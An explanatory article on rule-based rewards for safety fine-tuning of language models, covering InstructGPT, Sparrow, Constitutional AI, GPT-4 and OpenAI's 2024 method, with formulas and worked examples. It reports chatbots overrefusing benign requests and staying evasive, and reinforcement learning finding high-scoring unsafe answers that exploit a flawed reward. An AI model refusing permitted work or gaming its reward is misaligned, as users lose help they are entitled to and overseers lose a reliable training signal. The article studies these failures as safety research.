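# Rule-based rewards and synthetic safety data in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

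## Why replace human safety ratings with written rules?

A rule-based reward is a training score that measures how well a language model's answer follows a written safety policy. A second language model checks the answer against short yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer criticises the user". A formula turns the results into the score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

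The older way to teach a chatbot safe behaviour is to pay people to rate its answers. Rule-based rewards need far fewer of those ratings. They instead require a good deal of synthetic data (training text written by language models) and a policy precise enough to split into checkable statements.

With either method, safety training can go wrong in two ways. A chatbot may write malware for anyone who asks, or it may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process because the word "kill" looks dangerous. Researchers call the second error overrefusal. Developers have to track both errors, because a chatbot that refused everything would be safe but useless.

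### How fine-tuning works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it takes further training, called fine-tuning, to make it do what users ask. The standard method has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

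The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

The next step is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. The difference between two answers' scores represents the odds that a contractor prefers one to the other. If the scores are equal, the odds are even. If they differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

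Policy optimisation is the reinforcement-learning step. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model in training, which has nothing to do with a safety policy.) The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Leaving out an optional term that guards general language ability, Ouyang and colleagues maximised

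$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer that the model in training writes, and *r* is the reward. π is the probability that the model gives to that answer, and π_start is the probability under the supervised model from the first step. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the penalty for that answer is about 0.69β. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what labellers want, so without it training can find answers that score well but that no labeller would like.

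Most published work on safety rewards uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes better-than-expected answers more likely. It keeps the steps small by removing any gain from changing a probability by more than a set ratio in one update. The expected score usually comes from a second trained network, the critic, which is often as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic and compares each answer with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers in a group score the same, their scores provide no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers therefore tend to draw many more answers per prompt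 with GRPO than with PPO.

The reward, *r*, is the most important term in the objective for safety. The algorithm trains the model to increase whatever *r* measures, so the model also learns the habits and blind spots of the people whose choices shaped *r*.

### From a safety policy to a type of answer

Someone has to decide which answers count as safe before a model can be rewarded for giving them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that set out the method in full, divides that decision into two parts. A content policy lists the kinds of request that count as unsafe. The paper's policy covers four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), each with finer categories. A behaviour policy assigns a response type to every category.

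They used three response types:

- **Hard refusal.** A user asks for a malware program in C++. The ideal answer is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot help, without a lecture.
- **Soft refusal.** A user writes of being sad and wanting to end their life, or asks for a way to do it. The ideal answer acknowledges the user's emotional state with sympathy and declines to give any method.
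- **Compliance.** A user wants a story whose main character dies by suicide. The chatbot should write the story, as well as it can.

The last two examples belong to the same content area, so the topic alone does not determine the right response. The story request is a boundary prompt, a safe request that resembles an unsafe one. Requests to translate, summarise or classify hateful text that somebody else wrote are also boundary prompts, and a chatbot that judges requests by their vocabulary will get such prompts wrong.

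Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already discussed and agreed on both policies, and they described their version as a simplified example. A rule-based reward enforces a policy but does not help in choosing a good one.

### What raters reward when the instructions are loose

People can also apply such policies, and did for years, but instructions that leave gaps cause problems. Early in the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class.

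When instructions leave gaps, raters often fill them with caution. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier Anthropic assistant trained on human ratings. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers rewarding evasion. The crowdworkers had simply been told to choose the more harmless answer, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" met that instruction.

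When Bai and colleagues later told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers, the harmlessness gap between their helpful-only model (trained without safety data) and their safety-trained model became much smaller. This suggests that the wording of an instruction matters a great deal, but the team had also switched to a different supplier of workers, which may explain some of the change.

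Raters also have preferences of their own. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some raters who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, though nobody had told them to. The number is useless to users in other countries, and a reward model trained on such rankings will push the chatbot to give it to everyone. Correcting the preference means relabelling the old answers or collecting new ones.

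Developers have to collect human ratings again whenever the policy changes. If a developer decides that the chatbot should now answer a category of request it used to refuse, every earlier rating of that category rewards the wrong behavior. Mu and colleagues had a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, and the chatbot trained with it had a high rate of refusing requests it should have answered. Outdated labels cannot be the only cause, because new human labels in the same paper also pushed the chatbot towards refusing too much.

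Human ratings would also be hard to review as a whole, even if they were perfect. Training on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues pointed out that nobody can read through that many and summarise what they jointly teach, whereas people can read a written list of rules and dispute it.

### Sparrow, Constitutional AI and GPT-4

The idea of scoring answers against separate rules is older than the rule-based reward. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot built around 23 short rules, including bans on making threats, giving financial advice and pretending to have a body. Participants received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it did. This produced 14,576 dialogues with human ratings.

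The team used them to train a rule-conditioned reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of one rule as input and outputs the probability that Sparrow followed that rule. During reinforcement learning (with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO), they averaged the scores over all rules and added the result to an ordinary preference score. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

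Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one, the closest this early work came to testing the whole idea directly. Raters judged the same dialogues against the specific harm rules and against a catch-all rule not to make harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on general harm. A classifier that read the individual rules also did better than one trained only to flag a dialogue as unsafe. It ranked a rule-breaking dialogue above a clean one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other classifier. The two classifiers were also trained differently, so the rules may not explain all of that gap. The agreement figures do not have this problem, and they support the view that people judge narrow questions more consistently.

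Specific rules can miss harms that their writers did not anticipate. In the same experiment, people probed for harm in general in 566 dialogues, and in at least 19 of them they found a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

Sparrow still depended on people for every label, and human ratings are hardest to collect where safety matters most. To protect the raters' well-being, the team gathered less data on the more distressing rules, with 546 ratings for the rule against stereotypes compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. Training did not improve Sparrow's results on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that the smaller amount of data was one reason.

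Constitutional AI used no human harm labels. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them broad. One was to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. For each of 182,831 prompts, a language model received two answers and one principle drawn at random, and its choice became a label. The team mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. In an earlier stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive.

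The model trained on broad principles also developed bad habits. With too much training, its replies became harsh or included boilerplate comfort, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought this helped. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the definition of harm to the judging model, and it cannot specify that a refusal should be one sentence long or should not mention company policy. A company that runs a public chatbot needs to settle such details, and Mu and colleagues' main complaint was that broad principles leave them open.

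OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes what the company called rule-based reward models when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The name is a little misleading because OpenAI did not train a separate reward model for the purpose. GPT-4 itself graded the chatbot's answers zero-shot, that is, without worked examples in its instructions. It received the answer, a multiple-choice rubric and, optionally, the prompt. In the simplest version, the options were a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, and a safe answer that does not refuse.

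A fuller rubric had grades from A to R. A refusal earned an A only if it consisted solely of an apology beginning with "I" and a statement of inability, with no reasons and no mention of safety or law. During PPO, OpenAI rewarded refusals of prompts known to be harmful and answers to prompts known to be safe. Some of the safe prompts were harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be harmless.

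The motive was familiar from InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. OpenAI reported that an early GPT-4 behaved badly on prompts for which it had given labellers underspecified instructions, and that the model refused innocuous requests. The released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It is impossible to tell how much of that reduction came from the rubric grader, since OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, including the training data.

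### What changed in 2024

Mu and colleagues kept the machine grader but broke its task into smaller pieces. Instead of choosing once among as many as eighteen options, their grader answers one narrow question at a time about each answer, such as whether it "contains a short apology." They call the statements behind these questions propositions. They chose this approach because they had observed in practice that language models classify more accurately when the task is specific than when they must apply a long policy all at once. This fits what Glaese and colleagues had measured with human raters.

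Mu and colleagues combined the grader's verdicts into a single number by fitting a weight for each one. They fitted the weights on machine-written answers whose correct ranking follows from the policy. For example, a clean refusal of a malware request should outscore a preachy refusal, and both should outscore an answer that provides the malware. Sparrow's designers instead put the two kinds of score on a common scale and added them, without fitting weights or checking that the total ranked answers correctly.

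The resulting score is added to the score from a helpful-only reward model and used directly in reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI instead used its principles to produce labels, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used that model to train the chatbot. Mu and colleagues argued that detail can get lost in these intermediate steps. A direct score is also easier to change. After a policy revision, the developer edits the propositions and the grader's instructions instead of collecting new ratings, but still has to retrain the chatbot.

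Some of this was new compared with Sparrow and Constitutional AI, but not with OpenAI's own earlier work. For GPT-4, OpenAI had already added its grader's signal during PPO and computed weights so that the signal could override bad preferences in the reward model. The 2024 paper added the split into propositions, a full account of the fitting, and controlled comparisons with human labels. The researchers still labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. That is far fewer than Sparrow's 14,576 dialogues, but it makes the method rely heavily on a small group's reading of the policy. Mu and colleagues acknowledged that using a language model to give feedback reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's own biases.

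The method was in commercial use before the paper appeared. OpenAI stated in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. The results it reported there came from research models.

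## How does a written policy become a reward?

Mu and colleagues began with the kind of instruction a company would write for human raters. Their simplified example scores responses to requests that call for a hard refusal on a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement of inability gets a 7, each bad trait (such as judgemental language) lowers the score by a point, and any answer with disallowed content gets a 1. Their method turns such an instruction into a list of propositions for the grader to judge and a formula that combines the judgements.

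Lilian Weng, one of the paper's authors, argued in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that writing the list is much the same work as writing good instructions for people. A company that keeps narrowing a vague instruction to its raters, Weng said, is "left with the same rules we give to a model".

### Propositions

The paper lists 21 propositions. Some describe what a response does, such as answering the request fully or partly, stating an inability to comply, or including disallowed content. Others describe its manner, such as whether it contains insults or threats, appeals to a policy or law, or claims to have human feelings. A few matter only when a user mentions self-harm, such as whether the response includes an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state.

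The behaviour policy enters the calculation through marks. An automatic labeller first assigns each training prompt a response type, and the same proposition can carry a different mark for each type. These are seven of the 21:

| Proposition about the answer | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | Feature only |
| States an inability to comply | Required | Desired | Feature only |
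| Criticises the user or the request | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Feature only |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | Feature only |
| Provides resources, such as links | Not used | Absence desired | Not used |
| Answers completely and accurately | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

A reply to a suicidal user must encourage professional help, but the same encouragement is a flaw in a refusal of a malware request. The scoring also penalises soft refusals that provide links or other resources, such as the US hotline number that some human raters had favoured. One of the paper's sample replies about self-harm includes that number and is rated only "less good".

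A "feature only" proposition can affect the final score, but it does not help define whether the answer is good or bad overall.

### From yes-or-no questions to numbers

To test a proposition, the grader receives the conversation, the answer, a description of the policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and Mu and colleagues used those probabilities instead of the word the grader outputs. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, with the rest spread over other words, a natural estimate of the probability that the proposition is true is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8. That estimate is a feature, the paper's term for any number computed from a prompt and an answer.

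The grader was itself a helpful-only model, and Mu and colleagues found that it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

These rules differ from the "rule-based rewards" in work on mathematical reasoning because a language model does the judging, and questions such as whether a refusal is judgemental have no objective answer. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes two rewards behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that can be checked objectively. One was for a correct answer in the specified format, and the other was for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

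Keeping the probabilities preserves information that would be lost in a plain yes or no. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored groups of answers against lists of criteria and counted how often the totals put the whole group in the correct order. With a small grader, Mistral-7B, yes-or-no verdicts succeeded for 31% of the groups and probabilities for 75%. With a stronger grader, Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 63% and 85%. Much of the difference comes from ties, because yes-or-no verdicts often give two answers the same total, and a tie between answers of different quality counted as a failure.

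### Five classes

Mu and colleagues computed a second kind of feature, which describes the answer as a whole. They defined five classes: ideal, minimum acceptable style (the right behaviour with some stylistic flaws), unacceptable (the wrong behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content), illogical (does not follow from the conversation) and disallowed (contains any unsafe content).

The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of the propositions that define it. The paper illustrates this with a simplified set of rules for hard refusals that has three classes. An ideal answer refuses, is not judgemental and does not comply. A less good answer refuses and does not comply, but is judgemental. An unacceptable answer complies.

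Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the grader gives an answer a 0.95 probability of refusing, 0.80 of being judgemental and 0.02 of complying. The products are then:

- ideal: 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.186
- less good: 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.745
- unacceptable: 0.02

The three values add up to 0.951, so the last step is to divide each by that total. This gives the answer a probability of 0.20 of being ideal, 0.78 of being less good and 0.02 of being unacceptable. Multiplying the probabilities treats the judgements as independent, which is not quite true, because an insulting answer is usually judgemental too.

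The classes are useful because the final score is a weighted sum, which cannot require several conditions to hold together. If an apology and a statement of inability each earn one point, an answer that apologises and then supplies the malware still earns a point for the apology. The "ideal" feature rewards the combination because it is a product, which is high only if all its parts are high.

Adding the five classes to the propositions gives 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. None of the compliance propositions is marked "unacceptable", and a statement of inability, the clearest sign of overrefusal, belongs to no class. Much of the penalty for refusing a safe request therefore has to come from the weights on individual propositions.

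### The total reward

The rule-based reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The total reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here *R*_rm is the score from the helpful-only reward model, φ_i is the value of feature *i*, *w_i* is its weight and *N* is the number of features. *R*_tot replaces *r* in the reinforcement-learning objective. Training makes answers with a given feature more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative.

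The weighted sum is now a common way to build rewards from written criteria. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, gives it as the simple form of a rubric-based reward. Choosing the weights is the difficult part, because in safety training they must correct a reward model that often favours the wrong answer. Mu and colleagues plotted the helpful-only reward model's scores on prompts that called for a hard refusal, and the scores did not separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or disallowed answers.

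They fitted the weights on the comparison set, in which each prompt comes with four machine-written answers of different quality. The fitting program looks for weights that put the total rewards in the order that the policy requires, by minimising a hinge loss:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\bigl(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

*D* is the comparison set, *y_a* is the better answer and *y_b* is the worse one. If the better answer scores at least one point higher, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If it scores 0.4 higher, the pair adds 0.6, and if it scores 0.4 lower, the pair adds 1.4.

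### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented, but the class values come from an experiment in which Mu and colleagues set them by hand. A user asks for malware, so the policy calls for a hard refusal. The reward model ranks three possible responses in exactly the wrong order, giving 0.2 to an ideal refusal, 0.5 to a judgemental refusal and 1.5 to an answer with working malware.

The hand-set values are 1 for an ideal answer, −1/3 for an unacceptable one, such as a judgemental refusal, and −1 for a disallowed one. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the grader is certain of each answer's class and that no other features affect the reward.

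| Answer | Reward model | Class value | Total | Class value × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.17 | −3.33 | −2.83 |
| Malware | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −10 | −8.5 |

With the original class values, the ideal refusal moves from last place to first. But the malware still scores higher than the judgemental refusal, because a gap of two-thirds of a point between their class values cannot make up for the reward model's full point. The losses for each pair show where the problem lies:

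| Better answer, worse answer | Reward model alone | With class values | With class values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal, judgemental refusal | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal refusal, malware | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Judgemental refusal, malware | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Multiplying the class values by ten brings every loss to zero, and the rule scores now completely override the reward model's. The ideal refusal leads the malware by 18.7 points, far more than the one point needed. Mu and colleagues called the original values "underoptimized" and the multiplied ones "overoptimized".

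A fit can do better because it can adjust each value separately. In this example, values of 1.5, 0.2 and −1.8 give totals of 1.7, 0.7 and −0.3. Each answer then leads the next by exactly one point, and all three losses are zero. A real fit has to use one set of weights across thousands of prompts, so its losses will not usually all be zero.

Oversized weights magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose two answers to a safe request are equally good, but the grader wrongly shifts five percentage points of probability from "ideal" to "unacceptable" for one of them. That answer loses 0.07 points with the original class values and 0.67 with the multiplied ones. A 0.67-point error could easily outweigh a real difference in quality that the reward model had detected. In training, models with hand-set values generally refused more safe requests than models with fitted weights.

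The effect also depends on the training algorithm. Mu and colleagues used PPO. Wang and Xiong used GRPO, which in its usual form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the three invented answers formed one group, the ideal refusal would get a training signal of 1.34 with the original class values and 1.35 with the multiplied ones. The malware would go from −0.28 to −1.04, and the judgemental refusal from −1.06 to −0.31. GRPO therefore removes most of the difference in scale but keeps the order of the rewards, so the original values would still rank the malware above the judgemental refusal.

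### Why fitting takes minutes

An ordinary reward model is a large neural network, whereas the rule-based reward has between 18 and 23 weights for each response type, or 61 in total if none are shared. The grader and the reward model have already evaluated every answer in the comparison set before the fit begins, so the program can treat their outputs as a fixed table of numbers and adjust only the weights. The loss is also convex, so any local minimum the search finds is also a global minimum.

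Mu and colleagues fitted the weights with 1,000 steps of a standard optimiser and reported that this takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, although they used many more. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) includes the fitting script, a notebook and sample data with reward-model scores, so outsiders can repeat the fitting.

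Filling in the table takes much more compute. A large language model has to judge each of the about 27,000 answers in the full comparison set on 13 to 18 propositions, which comes to nearly 400,000 judgements.

The fit also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Mu and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that did not increase ranking errors on held-out data. Because the hinge loss stops falling once a lead reaches one point, adding weight decay favours weights just large enough to produce the right order. OpenAI's stated aim was for the rules to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide matters such as writing style.

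### Other ways to choose the weights

Many developers skip the fitting and give every criterion the same weight, which can favour the wrong answer. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than one that gets the city wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. Equal weights could likewise let a courteous, well-organised answer containing malware beat a blunt refusal.

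Another way to weight the criteria is to ask a language model which of two matters more, repeat this for every pair, and compute weights from the replies. This method doesn't require ranked answers. But the weights depend only on the prompt and the criteria, so the procedure doesn't adjust them to outweigh a reward model whose scores conflict with the criteria.

Equal weights can also give criteria unequal influence. Fan and colleagues point out that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the grader's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average score for those that do not. Suppose the grader's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer contains an apology, but only from 0.3 to 0.6 when it is judgemental. Equal weights would then give the apology nearly three times as much influence. In their data, the gap averaged 0.71 for probability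 scores and varied widely between criteria.

Fitting can compensate for this because it uses the scores the grader actually produces. Fan's team learned weights with a hinge loss, as Mu and colleagues did, but used a small network that chose new weights for every prompt. The learned weights beat equal ones in nine of ten comparisons, while weights supplied by the benchmark's designers did worse than equal ones in four. The gains from learning were mostly small. With probability scores, the closest match to Mu and colleagues' features, the share of correctly ordered groups rose by about 0.6 percentage points with either grader. These results modestly support fitting in general. Because the team's totals contained no reward-model score, the results don't test the case where fitting should matter most, when the weights have to reverse the reward model's order.

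Other teams set the balance by hand. Wang and Xiong average the results of their yes-or-no checks, multiply by 10 and subtract 7.5, which brings the rule score to about the size of the reward model's score. The subtraction shifts every answer's score equally, so the factor of 10 determines how much the rules count relative to the reward model. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows Mu and colleagues' style but uses fixed points, such as 1.5 for a safe answer to a harmful prompt and 1 for answering a sensitive prompt that deserves an answer.

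*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compares several ratios between three parts of a safety reward by training a model with each ratio, and settles on equal shares. Mu and colleagues could compare sets of weights before training anything, but a good fit only shows that the reward ranks a particular set of answers correctly, whereas a training run tests the finished model.

### Checking the order before training

Mu and colleagues held out some of the comparisons to test the fitted reward. Their main measure was the error rate, the share of comparisons involving an ideal answer in which the other answer scored higher. With their largest grader, the error rate was 0.3% for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. With their smallest, it was 5%, 23% and 33%. A developer could tell from the smallest grader's error rates, before running any reinforcement learning, that the reward was faulty.

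If the error rate is too high, the developer can add features, rewrite the grader's instructions or replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula. Mu and colleagues treated these changes as an outer loop, with the quick fit rerun after each one. The weighted sum was good enough in all their experiments.

The error rate can miss a wrong ranking among the non-ideal answers. In the worked example with the original class values, the ideal refusal scores higher than both other answers, so the error rate is zero. Yet the malware scores higher than the judgemental refusal. If the chatbot had not yet learned to refuse cleanly and produced only those two kinds of answer, training would push it towards the malware. The hinge loss counts that pair, so it can reveal the problem.

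The test answers also come from the same machine-written source as the answers used for fitting. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot will write answers that nobody planned for, and a low error rate on the comparison set does not guarantee that the reward will rank them correctly.

### Why not train a new reward model on the rules?

Once the rules can rank answers, a developer could use them to label comparisons for a new reward model, much as Constitutional AI did with its principles. Training would then take less compute, because a single network would score each answer, instead of a grader evaluating more than a dozen propositions about it.

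Mu and colleagues objected that the comparisons would have to cover every instruction in the right proportions. Their first chatbot trained on human safety labels refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. The raters had followed their instructions, but only a third of the safe prompts had an example of a refusal with a low rating. Across the safety set, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The reward model learned to favor refusals and scored needless ones almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only about 1% of its training comparisons.

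The team discovered the fault only after a full reinforcement-learning run. They repaired the data by replacing one answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. With a direct rule-based reward, the grader checks each refusal as the chatbot produces it, so the penalty for a needless refusal does not depend on how many similar examples people collected beforehand.

This is good evidence that a reward model can lose part of a policy, but the faulty labels came from people. Mu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the rules' own rankings, where they could have controlled the proportions from the start. Their experiments don't show how much of the policy a careful version of that approach would lose.

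OpenAI had earlier combined the two approaches for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it weighted the grader's signal and also rewrote some of the reward model's training data that conflicted with that signal. In the 2024 method, the reward model is left unchanged and all the correction comes from the weights, so they suit only the reward model they were fitted to. A developer who replaces that model has to score the comparison set again and refit the weights, but can reuse the grader's judgements.

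### Why keep the helpful-only reward?

Mu and colleagues kept the reward model for safety prompts, even though it often gives unsafe answers high scores, because many of these prompts are safe requests that deserve a good answer and the propositions measure little about quality. One proposition covers whether an answer is complete and accurate, but none distinguishes a moving story about suicide from a dull one. For safe requests, they used the rules to discourage refusals and other easily detected faults, and the reward model to score how helpful the answer was.

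Because the two scores are added, a high enough score from the reward model can always outweigh the rules. With the fitted values in the worked example, the ideal refusal has a total of 1.7 and a disallowed answer loses 1.8 points, so an answer with malware would outscore the refusal if the reward model gave it more than 3.5. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so it may find one like this. With the multiplied class values, the threshold would be 20.2, but the grader's small errors would count for ten times as much. Some later designs multiply parts of the reward instead of adding them, so that a single failed check can cancel the rest.

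## Where do the prompts, gold labels and synthetic answers come from?

Mu and colleagues needed three datasets before training could start. They gathered about 6,700 safety prompts for the chatbot to answer, labelled 518 answers by hand (the gold set) to find instructions that make the grader accurate, and had a language model write a comparison set of ranked answers for fitting the weights. The reward needed human labels only for the gold set.

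### Safety prompts

Each safety prompt is a conversation that ends with a user message. Some contain an unsafe request, and the rest are ordinary requests and boundary prompts, which the chatbot should answer. Without those safe requests, training could not penalise needless refusals.

Mu and colleagues found and labeled the prompts with a moderation model, a classifier that detects unsafe content in text. They trained their own for the paper, similar to the one OpenAI already offered to developers. The model assigns each prompt to a category of the content policy, and the category determines the response type. If no existing classifier covers a policy, the developer has to make one first, for instance by writing classification instructions for a language model.

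Human annotators labelled the same prompts for a rival chatbot trained on human ratings, which allows a check on the automatic labels:

| Response type | Prompts, automatic labels | Prompts, human labels | Agreement | Answers in gold set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3,230 | 2,995 | 85% | 268 |
| Hard refusal | 2,959 | 3,152 | 90% | 132 |
| Soft refusal | 562 | 604 | 96% | 118 |
| Total | 6,751 | 6,751 | about 88% | 518 |

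Agreement here means the share of automatic labels that matched the human ones, and the two disagreed on roughly 800 prompts. Some of those may be human mistakes, but each automatic mistake matters because the label determines which rules apply. If the classifier wrongly marks a safe request as a hard refusal, the reward requires an apology and treats a full answer as unacceptable. Training will then push the chatbot towards overrefusal even if the grader judges every proposition correctly. The opposite mistake probably does less damage because disallowed content counts against an answer under every response type, although a clean refusal no longer earns credit as ideal.

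OpenAI took most of its prompts for GPT-4 from real conversations, with users' consent. Models and human reviewers sorted them by content category. OpenAI also added model-written prompts and prompts from existing datasets and red teamers (people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour).

### The gold set

The 518 conversations in the gold set are machine-written too. Mu and colleagues generated them to cover a wide range of safety categories and propositions, then marked each proposition true or false for the last answer in each conversation. If they marked only the 13 to 18 propositions that the reward uses for each response type, they made about 7,600 judgements.

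The researchers used the marks as an answer key to improve the grader's instructions. Working on one proposition at a time, they ran the grader on the gold set, read its mistakes, rewrote the instructions and ran it again, often several times. As a hypothetical example, if the grader counted "Unfortunately, that isn't possible" as an apology, a researcher could add that sentence to the instructions as an example of a reply with no apology.

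The correction applies to every answer the grader judges afterward. With human raters, Mu and colleagues needed weekly audits just to find the gaps in the instructions.

They tested graders of four sizes. The largest was comparable to GPT-4, and the next took about 0.5% as much computing power to train. These are the mean accuracies on the gold set, with the four propositions on which the largest grader did worst and three others:

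| Proposition | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean of all 21** | **43.8%** | **68.1%** | **74.8%** | **93.6%** |
| Answers completely and accurately ("fully complies") | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Suggests specific solutions | 54.4% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 86.2% |
| Gently encourages the user to seek help | 74.6% | 34.5% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
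| States an inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Contains insults | 2.0% | 66.1% | 92.2% | 99.2% |

"Fully complies" is probably the hardest proposition to grade because the grader needs the right answer to the user's question, whereas it can identify an apology from the text alone. The grader is therefore least reliable on the proposition closest to helpfulness, which is another reason to keep the helpful-only reward model. The grader is much better at recognising a statement of inability, and so at catching overrefusal.

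The medium grader did far worse than the small one at recognising a statement of inability. A larger grader is therefore not always more accurate, and a developer who changes graders has to recheck every proposition. This comparison doesn't measure how grader size affects the finished chatbot.

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss on average and scored only 2.0% on insults. The most likely explanation is that it said "yes" nearly every time and that only about 2% of the answers it graded contained an insult. If so, a grader that always said "no" would have scored about 98%, only slightly below the largest grader's 99.2%. With so few insults in the set, the 99.2% doesn't show how many the largest grader would catch. Separate figures for insults missed and insults wrongly reported would be more informative.

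The accuracies may also be somewhat inflated. Mu and colleagues divided the gold set into 351 answers for training and 167 for testing, but the reported figures seem to cover both parts. The 99.2% accuracy for insults, for example, equals 248 correct out of 250, and the full set has 250 answers to prompts that call for a refusal. The test part has only 95 such answers, and no whole number out of 95 comes to 99.2%. The researchers had rewritten the instructions to fix mistakes on some of these answers, so accuracy on new ones could be lower. OpenAI released the gold set under an open licence, so outsiders can check the labels and run their own graders on the answers.

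### How the comparison set is made

The developer knows how good each answer in the comparison set is, because a program requested it at that quality. For a request for malware in C++, the process goes like this:

1. The developer's program decides which four answers it needs. For a hard refusal, these are a perfect refusal, two poor answers with randomly chosen flaws (such as judgemental language or a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation), and an answer that supplies the malware.
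2. The program turns each description into instructions for a helpful-only model, which writes a candidate answer. A safety-trained model would probably refuse to write the malware, and the set would lack its worst example.
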